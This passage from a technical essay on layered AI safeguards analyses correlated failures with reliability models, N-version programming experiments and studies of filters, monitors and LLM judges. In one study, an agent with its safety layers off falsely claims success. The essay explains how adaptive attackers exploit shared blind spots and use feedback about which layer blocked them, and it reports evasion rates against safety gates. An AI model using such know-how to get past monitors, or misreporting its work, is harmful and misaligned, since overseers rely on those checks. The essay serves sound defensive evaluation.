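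The pair misses 8.3% of attacks, more than eight times what independence predicts, even though the layers are independent on each case. An attack that the filter misses is probably a hard one, so the monitor will probably miss it too. In general, the joint miss rate of two such layers is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Since a variance is never negative, the joint miss rate can never be lower than independence predicts, and it matches that prediction only if all cases are equally hard.

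The models diverge as more layers are added, each of which misses 10% alone.

| Layers | Independent | Beta-factor, β = 0.1 | Eckhardt-Lee, one case in ten hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 3.9% |

The values in the last column keep falling toward zero as layers are added, since even a hard attack will eventually meet a layer that stops it. But it takes 25 layers to get below 1%.

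Measuring a pair of layers is not enough to predict how a larger stack will perform, because quite different models can fit the same pair. For example, a beta-factor model fits the joint miss rate of 3.7% from the correlation of 0.3 if a shared cause accounts for about 32% of each layer's misses. The joint miss rate then falls to 3.3% with three layers and 3.2% with ten. An Eckhardt-Lee model also fits if a tenth of cases are hard (each layer misses them with probability 0.59) and the rest are fairly easy (0.045). Under this model, the rate falls to 2.1% with three layers and 0.05% with ten. A prediction about a larger stack therefore needs either a trial of that stack or a reason to believe one of the models.

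Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller removed the pessimism from the model in 1989 by letting the layers differ in what they find hard. Eckhardt and Lee had in effect assumed that all the teams worked in the same way. If two teams use different methods, each method has its own list of difficulties, and the joint miss rate becomes

p × q + the covariance of the two difficulties.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half the attacks spread a request over many conversations, and the filter misses 19% of these while the monitor misses 1%. The other half use coded language, and the miss rates are reversed. Each layer misses 10% overall, but the pair misses only 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.19% of each kind, about a fifth of the 1% expected under independence. So layers built differently can do better than independence if the cases hard for one are easy for the other, which using different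 methods doesn't guarantee.

These results change how one should read a claim that layers fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual argument, in which two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands give a combined rate of one in 100 million, and call it simplistic. Some situations are "just plain hard to interpret", they say, and all the components may fail in them together. Their example is an accident in which a pedestrian ended up under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and they ask whether any test set would have included it. They add that hard cases do not seem to thin out as engineers work through them. In their view no feasible test can establish independence at such low rates, though a test can support modest confidence in it or reveal signs of its absence. (John Knight and Nancy Leveson found such signs in a 1986 experiment on separately written programs.)

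Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diverse layers, but they make a weaker claim about what the layers achieve. A nuclear plant, for example, has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. The sufficiency claim rests on the shutdown system alone. Engineers claim only that the limitation system reduces how often an expensive shutdown is needed. This is a benefit claim, which is much easier to support.

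### What "synergy" is measured against

Developers who say that layers "reinforce" one another seem to claim more than that the layers help. Pharmacologists have argued for decades about what the equivalent word for drugs, *synergy*, means. Two of their answers show how much such a claim depends on the fourth blank, the comparison.

Chester Bliss proposed in 1939 to compare a combination with what independent action would produce. If one drug leaves 60% of bacteria alive and another leaves 50%, together they should leave 30%, and fewer survivors than that count as synergy. This is the independence claim with bacteria in place of attacks. Siegfried Loewe had suggested another standard in the 1920s, based on doses. If doses a and b of two drugs together produce some effect, and it would take dose A of the first alone or dose B of the second alone to produce the same effect, the drugs show no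 interaction when

a/A + b/B = 1.

A sum below 1 counts as synergy, since the combination then needs less of the drugs than either would need alone.

The two standards can give different results for a single drug. Suppose one unit kills 10% of bacteria and two units kill 60%. A chemist puts the drug in two bottles with different labels and gives one unit from each. By Bliss's standard, the mixture should kill 19%, so a kill rate of 60% looks like strong synergy between the drug and itself. By Loewe's standard, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which means there is no synergy.

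For safety layers, a natural equivalent of the dose is the share of honest requests that a layer wrongly blocks. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks when it blocks 1% of honest requests, and 6% when it is tightened to block 2%. The monitor performs the same way. Running both at the looser setting blocks 2% of honest requests and misses 4% of attacks, which is clearly better than either layer alone at that setting. The pair falls short of Bliss's standard, because independent layers would miss only 1% of attacks. It shows synergy by Loewe's standard, because a single layer that blocked 2% of honest requests would miss 6% of attacks. The claim that "the layers are synergistic" is therefore ambiguous until its author names the standard. A developer deciding whether to build a second layer or tighten the first should probably prefer Loewe's, which compares the two options at the same rate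 of wrongly blocked requests.

### When the attacker chooses the cases

Every miss rate so far has been an average over a fixed threat population. An *adaptive attacker* studies the layers and chooses cases that defeat them, so the average may not apply to him. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, two layers miss 8.3% of attacks overall. An attacker who has worked out which tenth of attacks are hard to catch will send only those, and each gets through with probability 0.91², or 83%. Two attempts give him a 97% chance of at least one success. In the Littlewood-Miller example, he gains nothing by choosing between the two kinds of attack, because both get through at the same rate of 0.19%.

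The claim has therefore changed from "on average, attacks of this sort succeed at most so often" to "no attacker of this sort can succeed more often than that". The new claim concerns the worst case, which testing each layer separately does not establish. In the first example, each layer's worst-case miss rate is 91%, and multiplying the two rates gives 83%. That figure is right because both layers are weak against the same attacks. In the second example, each layer's worst-case miss rate is 19%, and multiplying gives 3.6%. That figure is nearly twenty times too high because the attack that best fools the filter is the one the monitor catches most easily.

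Persistence also matters. At 0.19% per attempt, an attacker whose attempts are independent has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 365 attempts, which a program can make in minutes. What he learns from each failure may matter even more. Suppose that one random variation in 100 beats the filter and one in 100 beats the monitor. If the system only reports that the request failed, he needs about 10,000 attempts on average to beat both. If it reveals which layer stopped him, and he can keep the variation that beat the filter while he works on the monitor, he needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in all.

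So the second blank has to describe the attackers as well as their attacks, including their skill, time, access, number of attempts and the feedback they get from the system when they fail. The third should count successful attackers as well as successful attempts. Even then, as with Bowman's tests of his bumpers, one successful attack can refute the claim, but failed attacks support it only slightly. A developer can make the prediction more testable by making it less general, for example by predicting that at most two of 20 professional teams, each with a week and full documentation, will get past the stack. This is again an average, but over the kind of attackers the developer is worried about.

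### What proofs about combinations establish

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, so a mathematical proof may avoid this difficulty where those assumptions hold. Two works from 2026 prove theorems about combined systems, and both results depend largely on their assumptions.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, collects what the thesis calls impossibility specifications. Each is a proven limit on AI systems, restated as a design rule with a boundary and a cost for crossing it. One of them combines two safeguards in an imagined marketplace where AI agents bid for tasks. Auction rules make honest bidding worthwhile, and a cryptographic check confirms that an agent ran the computation it promised. Guo proves that without the check, losses can grow with the number of tasks, and that without the auction rules they can grow with the number of agents. With both, the expected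 loss is at most proportional to

(ε + e^−κ) × the value of the most valuable task,

where ε is the chance that an agent misreports and κ measures the strength of the cryptography.

The two terms add because harm follows if either safeguard fails. The auction rules and the check protect against different kinds of cheating, so neither can stop cheating that gets past the other. At ordinary cryptographic strength the second term is negligible, and Guo puts ε at no more than 0.16 for GPT-4, so the bound stays at about 16% of the top task's value however good the check becomes. Guo derives independence between the two kinds of failure by treating the cryptographic hash function as a source of perfectly random numbers. But the proof then adds the two probabilities, which is valid with or without independence because the chance that at least one of two things happens never exceeds the sum of their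 chances.

The claimed gain from combining the check with the auction rules is also less secure than it looks. A line in the proof multiplies ε by the number of agents, and the final formula absorbs that number into a constant. Guo compares this with the loss without auction rules, which grows with the same number. The proof therefore shows clearly what the check contributes, but not what the auction rules contribute. A test could refute the value of ε by finding a model that misreports more often. No test could refute the perfectly random hash function, because it is an idealisation, but Guo also gives a bound for ordinary hash functions that is almost as good.

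A second theorem concerns a model that reasons in n steps and looks up evidence as it goes. Guo bounds its reliability by

(1 − ε)ⁿ × q^(n(1 − η)),

where ε is now the chance of an error at each step, q is the quality of the retrieved evidence and η is the share of that evidence the model can carry forward. With Guo's values of 0.03, 0.6 and 0.7, a chain of five steps can be reliable at most 40% of the time. The result assumes that errors at successive steps are independent given what came before, which Guo calls plausible "but not argued rigorously". A confusing prompt or a gap in the training data could cause errors at several steps.

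Testers could check this assumption by recording whether errors cluster. Clustering would make the chain more reliable than independence predicts, because every step has to succeed and fewer chains fail when the errors are concentrated in a few of them. In a stack of layers, where one success is enough, clustering would make the system less reliable than independence predicts. If a system got 60% of its five-step chains right, the bound or one of the assumptions behind it would be wrong.

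Guo also reports being unable to prove a guarantee for combining methods that adapt a model with methods that ground its answers in retrieved documents. The guarantees for adaptation hold on average over training samples, while those for grounding apply to individual inputs. Adapting the model can also change which documents it retrieves, and both kinds of error may come from the same training data. Putting a filter in front of a newly fine-tuned model raises much the same problems.

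Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the danger that a model develops aims of its own. They propose a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The guardrail gets its estimate of harm from the Predictor itself, so the two layers share their most important component. The theorem accounts for this by calling a Predictor dangerous only if it would raise the odds of harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It then says that

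probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper groups Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. If C were a million, the theorem would still be true, but the upper bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The paper acknowledges that the proof is only algebra once C is assumed to exist, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

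They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. They concede that this property is difficult to test from outside. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For a chatbot to gradually damage the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to err 10,000 times in the same direction. If one Predictor in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

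Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The caution is needed because a common cause would invalidate the figure. If one Predictor in 10,000 in a group had a single flaw that made it underrate every such turn, R for that group would be at least one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that such a broad flaw would tend to worsen the Predictor's score and move it into a different group. Whether it would must depend on how much of the training objective concerns such conversations, which can be investigated.

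According to the paper, researchers could train many Predictors, search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores, and refute a claimed small R by finding a lot of them. Finding none would not certify that R is small. A further assumption is that a perfectly honest Predictor with this guardrail stays within the limit over a whole deployment. Developers would have to check this for each system, since many answers that are each acceptable might add up to an unacceptable risk. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, which excludes the case of the supposed security consultant who wants to break into a hospital.

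### Grading a claim by its weakest evidence

Singh and colleagues take a more modest approach and grade the evidence. They list 15 dimensions on which a test environment can support a claim, such as realistic timing, containment and credible attacks, and grade each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. A claim about deployment gets the lowest grade among the dimensions it requires. For example, an agent might complete its tasks in a simulated web environment, with excellent records of everything it did. If nobody has tested containment with real accounts, the evidence that the agent is safe to use on them is graded absent, and better records will not raise the grade. The tester can still make the narrower claim that the agent completed its tasks in the simulation.

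This weakest-link rule is consistent with the arithmetic of layers, in which a stack misses no more than its best layer. The arithmetic covers layers, any one of which can stop an attack, while the rule covers pieces of evidence that are all necessary. Adding a guard can make some evidence unnecessary, but only if the guard does not depend on the thing it replaces. A guard that relies on the same easily fooled sensors as the main system does not strengthen the claim.

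Zhao applies a similar minimum to the components themselves, suggesting that when two models vote, the robustness of the pair might be the lower of their scores. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.6. Zhao calls this estimate conservative, but it can be too high. If the pair is right only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it will be right only 40% of the time. If one correct model is enough, the pair will be right at least 80% of the time. Predicting the pair's robustness therefore requires knowing how their votes are combined and which inputs both models fail on.

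Singh and colleagues avoid this mistake by saying that their rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower limit on reliability, and that strong grades on every dimension do not prove the evidence sufficient as a whole. The rule can stop a tester from claiming too much, but it cannot fill in the fifth blank. Excellent evidence might show that two layers together miss 8.3% of attacks, and that claim would deserve the top grade.

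## Experiments on redundant software

Engineers often install a spare pump because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. A second copy of a program gives no such protection, because it contains the same bugs. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed *N-version programming* to get around this problem. Several teams independently write the same program from the same specification. A computer then runs all N versions on each input and takes the majority answer. With three versions, a bug in one does no harm if the other two are right.

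The promised reliability depended on the claim that separately written versions fail independently. If that holds and three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions need not be very good, and someone even suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. The Swedish railways used a similar pair around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

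The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that separate teams would have a low probability of making similar errors. He put no number on "low", so no result could have contradicted him. John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested the more precise claim that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Earlier experiments could not settle this. In two of them, the researchers assumed an answer was correct if both programs gave it, so they would have missed a shared mistake.

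### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions (such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults that the experiment was meant to detect.

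The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. Since each input represented an unusual event on the radar, Knight and Leveson estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of operation.

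Their null hypothesis was that the versions fail independently. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

Two or more versions should therefore fail together on 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) inputs. The paper doesn't give the resulting number, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post about software engineering data on the blog The Shape of Code, calculates it as 127 from the published failure rates.

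At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on 119. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed. Knight and Leveson put the gap between the expected and observed numbers of shared failures at 100.51 standard deviations; 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed.

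One pair of versions shows how strong the dependence could be. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, or 0.23% of the total. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, and version 3 failed on 325 of those. Version 3 therefore failed on 35% of the inputs where version 20 failed, about 150 times its overall rate, although the two were written on opposite sides of the country.

### What the programmers got wrong together

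Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved two or more versions. The faults found in only one version tended to be simple slips, such as typing y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but a cosine hardly changes near 0 or 180 degrees, and the program compared numbers only to limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 180 degrees at one of them but not for an angle of zero. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of those failures occurred on inputs where the first version also failed.

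Versions that share a mistake may still rarely fail together. The cosine mistake made two or more versions fail on the same input only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that apparently different errors, in different parts of a solution, could cause correlated failures because some inputs were difficult to handle in several parts of the problem. Eckhardt and Lee's model of easy and hard cases fits this result well.

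Knight and Leveson also suggested that debugging might remove shared faults less often than other faults. Compilers and tests catch most slips but miss a misconception about geometry, particularly if whoever writes the tests shares it. If this is right, testing each version harder improves the versions but increases the share of their remaining failures that they have in common.

### The advocates reply

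Avizienis and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one, sometimes with visible irritation.

The main objection was that the students had not done N-version programming, which the critics described as a rigorous process with rules for isolation, communication and testing. They conjectured that a disciplined team would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported a failure rate. Duhem foresaw this kind of dispute, in which each side can blame a different assumption. But the objection does predict that stricter development will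 restore independence.

The critics said that a later UCLA experiment, with six versions in six languages, had confirmed this. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only two were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, which is a property of failures, and that nobody had published the relevant analysis. They also noted that two of the five faults that testing found after acceptance were identical, a much higher share than before. These numbers are tiny, though, and code inspection later found six more faults that were all different. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, was a fairer test. It used 20 versions from four universities and also found that the versions did not fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson, its programmers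 worked in much the same way as the UCLA ones, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the study.

Another objection was that the 1986 experiment counted a failure whenever a majority of versions was wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. If two versions give different wrong answers, a voter can at least detect a disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too, but whether it has depends on the application, as the red signals in Gothenburg show. Their better reply was that the outcome did not change when they repeated the vote separately on each of the 241 results. Each result is a yes-or-no answer, so two versions that get it wrong always give the same answer.

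Neither side had much evidence about professional programmers. The critics complained of "classroom programmers", but their own experiments used students too. Knight and Leveson guessed that students' errors would be more random than professionals', which would make their result conservative. They also pointed out that one of their most experienced participants had made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with no professional experience, but one programmer cannot establish how professionals in general would perform.

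### Several versions or one good one

The refutation was narrower than many readers thought. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that their result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work", and their own figures show that it did work. An average version failed on 702 inputs per million. The number of versions that failed on each input is enough to calculate how every possible trio would have voted. The average trio would have failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with about one if failures were independent. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of 19, but left about 34 times as many as an engineer relying on independence would have expected.

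The gain is measured against an average version. Six versions never failed and no trio could improve on them, so the stricter benefit claim that a combination beats its best member is false for any trio that includes one of the six. However, someone who commissions three programs may not know which is best.

In his 1997 article "N-Version Design Versus One Good Version", the software engineer Les Hatton asked whether several versions of a program are better than one good version. His answer, as summarised in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), was that several versions can give useful gains in practice even when their failures are not independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, also conclude that diverse software was more reliable "on average" than a single version in the known experiments.

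The opposing view is that voting improves reliability, but too little to justify the expense. Pike (2009) argues this in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, citing a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha asked whether a team with limited time and money should build three versions or spend everything on one, and nearly always preferred one. On the 1986 figures, the single version would have to fail 19 times less often than the average student's program to match three programs voting together. Experiments on voting alone cannot show whether three times the effort would achieve that. Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with its alternatives.

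Twenty-seven versions of one program are also a small basis for general conclusions. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to a single specification, using the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. With that many programs, a researcher can estimate the difficulty of each input directly from the share of programs that fail on it. Van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), drew on more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 specifications, all from an online contest that checks entries automatically. This range of specifications largely addresses Knight and Leveson's warning that their result might hold only for their problem, though contest entrants are not teams building a product. Researchers can also use such a collection to test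 whether rules that force programs to differ have any effect, as *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* does.

### Versions written by language models

Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, which has revived interest in the method. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, gave each agent the original specification, and applied the same entry test of 200 cases. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed and were then tested on a million random inputs.

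| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a voting trio | 37 | 131 |
| Average failures of a voting trio, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

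The agents' versions did not fail independently either. Inputs on which at least two versions failed were under four times as common as expected under independence, compared with ten times for the students' versions. But the agents' trios failed over 400 times as often as expected, compared with 34 times for the students' trios. The two measures disagree about which group came closer to independence because the first counts an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which 18 fail.

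The published figures imply that about 18 of the agents' programs failed together, on nearly the same 419 inputs. Most of them contained the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one would cover them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Voting could not correct the mistake when two programs in a trio shared it. About 68% of trios never failed, and the rest failed on 416 inputs on average. Voting removed almost all the failures caused by faults unique to one program.

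Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the first figure. Without it, the average version fails 173 times. Voting protected well against picking a bad program, but much less well against a misunderstanding that more than a third of the programs shared. The specification and descriptions of the original faults have also been in print for decades and may have been in the agents' training data, which may have helped or hindered them.

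Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many problems rather than one program in depth. They asked twelve models to solve 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. On average across the problems, 88% of the remaining solutions were fully correct. Voting among five solutions raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, this share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

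No combination did better than the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS alone got 98% right, and pairing it with its strongest partner, GPT-4.1-mini, gave 97%. A majority vote can do worse than the best model because two weaker programs can overrule a better one. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the arrangement of its contents mattered. Anyone counting failure patterns would have greatly overestimated how diverse the programs were.

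Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The overlap score, measured in standard deviations above the level expected from independent failures, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise occurred because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. A rough correction for this leaves a smaller but real increase in the correlation, from about 0.68 to 0.77.

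### What carries over to AI safeguards

Knight and Leveson could refute the independence claim because they could calculate, from each version's failure rate, how many coincident failures it implied. They recorded every version's result on every input, so they could compare the expected and actual overlap without first agreeing on why the programs failed. Readers cannot make this comparison if a developer publishes only the total number of attacks that each safeguard misses. Knight and Leveson needed a million inputs because the programs failed so rarely. Two versions with the average failure rate would both fail by chance on about one input in two million. At the far lower failure rates required of aircraft software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at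 all. Present-day AI safeguards fail far more often than Knight and Leveson's programs did, so a tester can learn something from a few thousand cases.

The numbers from these experiments do not transfer to AI safeguards. A system of three voting programs fails when two of them fail, whereas an attack has to get past every layer that could stop it, so a strong monitor can still stop an attack that a weak filter misses. The program versions also all did the same job from the same specification, while a filter, a sandbox and a human reviewer do different jobs. The layers' failures might therefore have less in common, although the experiments with different languages and prompts are a reason not to assume so. Knight and Leveson also had a reference program that gave the right answer to every input. Testers of AI safeguards often have to rely on graders to decide whether an output is harmful,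 and a grader's mistake can look like a joint miss or hide one.

By far the largest difference is that nobody was trying to make the programs fail. Independence in these experiments refers to failures on randomly drawn inputs. A trio of agents' programs with the circle mistake fails on about 0.04% of random inputs, but someone who knew of the mistake could make it fail almost every time by sending only nearly straight lines of points with a suitable radius.

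## Experiments on AI safeguards

The most common experiment on a stack of AI safeguards is an *ablation*, which removes a layer and measures the change in failures. It shows only what that layer adds to the remaining ones. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined 19 layered defences against instructions hidden in material that a model reads. For 16 of them, the developers had measured each layer's contribution by removing or isolating components.

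### Switching layers off

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) puts four stages around a small language model. An input check screens each request, a classifier identifies what the user wants, a retrieval stage looks for relevant documents, and an output check examines the answer before the user sees it. The researchers sent the system 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, with the input and output checks on and off.

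| Input check | Output check | Successful attacks in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 (0.25%) |
| Off | On | 27 (6.75%) |
| On | Off | 1 (0.25%) |
| Off | Off | 66 (16.5%) |

This is a small *factorial trial*, which switches layers on and off in combination to measure how they interact. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that failures rise from 0.25% to 6.75% to 16.5% as they remove the stages one by one. They remove the input check first, and in that order both checks seem to matter. If the output check is removed first, the failure rates are 0.25%, 0.25% and 16.5%, and the output check seems to do nothing. Working alone, the output check stopped 39 of the 66 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but behind the input check it made no visible difference.

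The two checks together missed as many attacks as the input check alone, so the trial found no benefit in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to HarmBench, which mainly tests obviously harmful requests. They tested the output check separately on invented facts and on answers that the retrieved documents did not support. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that evidence of a benefit would have to come from tests on a different set of threats.

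The table also allows a test of independence. With the input check off, the output check let through 27 of 66 attacks, or 41%. If it lets through the same share of whatever gets past the input check, the failure rate with only the input check running should be

0.25% × 16.5 / 6.75 = 0.61%,

or about 2.4 attacks in 400. The actual count was one. The difference tells us nothing, because when 2.4 failures are expected, one or none will turn up about 30% of the time. The prediction is also very uncertain, since it depends on the full system's single failure. A true failure rate anywhere between 0.006% and 1.4% is compatible with one failure in 400, so the predicted count could be anything from zero to about 14. The result is equally compatible with complete overlap, in which the output check misses everything that the input check misses. Telling the two apart would take dozens of input-check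 misses, and at this rate that means sending more than 10,000 requests.

The 0.25% figure is also specific to HarmBench. The system failed to block 12% of 200 harmful prompts from another collection, and it wrongly blocked 10.5% of 200 harmless ones. A developer who cited 0.25% to support a sufficiency claim would have to say which requests users are likely to send.

Ablations can also mislead when earlier stages determine what reaches a later one. Suppose 19 in 20 of the messages that reach a detector are attacks. Deleting the detector makes the system much worse, but this doesn't show that the detector is good at telling attacks from honest messages, because a program that blocked everything it received would have caught just as many attacks. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* therefore recommends a second trial, in which the tester replaces the stage with one that always gives the same verdict.

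Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, removed safety layers as a group from an AI agent that operates business software. Their system shows the agent only the actions that the current user may perform, validates the details of each action, asks for clarification when a name is ambiguous, and can require a person's confirmation. The business application also runs its own checks, which Sohail and Haider describe as additional defence in depth. In 25 scenarios covering seven kinds of failure, the full system completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With safety layers disabled, the agent completed 17. The application's own checks still caught most violations, but they allowed two changes to the wrong record because the user had permission to make such changes and the details were in the correct form.

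If the application's checks had caught everything, the extra layers would have had no safety benefit in these scenarios. The two unsafe outcomes that got past those checks are evidence of a benefit, and the explanation for them is convincing, but there are only two. If two unsafe outcomes fell at random among 50 runs, both would land in the less protected half about one time in four. The lack of failures in the full system is also weak evidence that its safeguards are sufficient, since a system that fails one time in ten would get through 25 trials without a failure about 7% of the time.

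Sohail and Haider say that only the requests for clarification and confirmation can catch a change to the wrong record. They compared manual work, the agent with its safety layers disabled, and the full system, but did not test either kind of request without the other. Their results therefore cannot show whether one is redundant for this kind of error, as it would be if the other alone stopped both wrong-record changes. Unexpectedly, the agent completed more tasks with the safety layers on, because it could use validation errors to work out what to correct. With the layers off, it retried blindly or claimed success when it had failed.

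*Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* reports a much larger trial, with 11,700 runs. It crossed the type of safety gate, including a placebo version, with the source of the temptation to misbehave and the state of a ledger. The type of gate mattered most by far, accounting for 92% of the variation that remained after setting aside the effects of the other factors. This is good evidence that the gate has an effect, but not that it works well with the ledger, which depends on whether the gate's effect changes with the state of the ledger. Among opponents that adapted to the gate, a language model evaded it in 46% of attempts, human testers in 51%, and an automated search in 94%.

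### Counting what two layers both miss

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, recorded every layer's verdict on every case, as Knight and Leveson did with their 27 programs, whereas an ablation counts the failures of a whole stack. The cases were 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models, called judges, that read the action and gave a verdict. Three of the judges were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

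| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Sonnet and Opus | 17.0%, 10.5% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

Multiplying the miss rates works well for estimating how often the rules and a judge both miss a harmful action, but for two judges the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly five. Opus missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. Of those 59, the rules missed seven (12%, close to their usual rate), Haiku missed 29 (49%), and Sonnet missed 49 (83%).

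Yang converts these results into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. The formula is

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate),

where the typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates. For Haiku and Opus, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of a layer. The rules and Opus together are worth 2.06 layers. All five layers in the main comparison, including a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are worth about 2.3. Two harmful actions got past all five, where independence would predict about 0.002.

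Using a second judge from another company did not help much. A judge from DeepSeek, paired with each of the other judges, was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, about the same as two judges from one company. A layer's own accuracy also did not predict how much it would add to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but a stack of the rules and any three judges caught no more actions than before, because the judges already caught the actions that the extra rules added.

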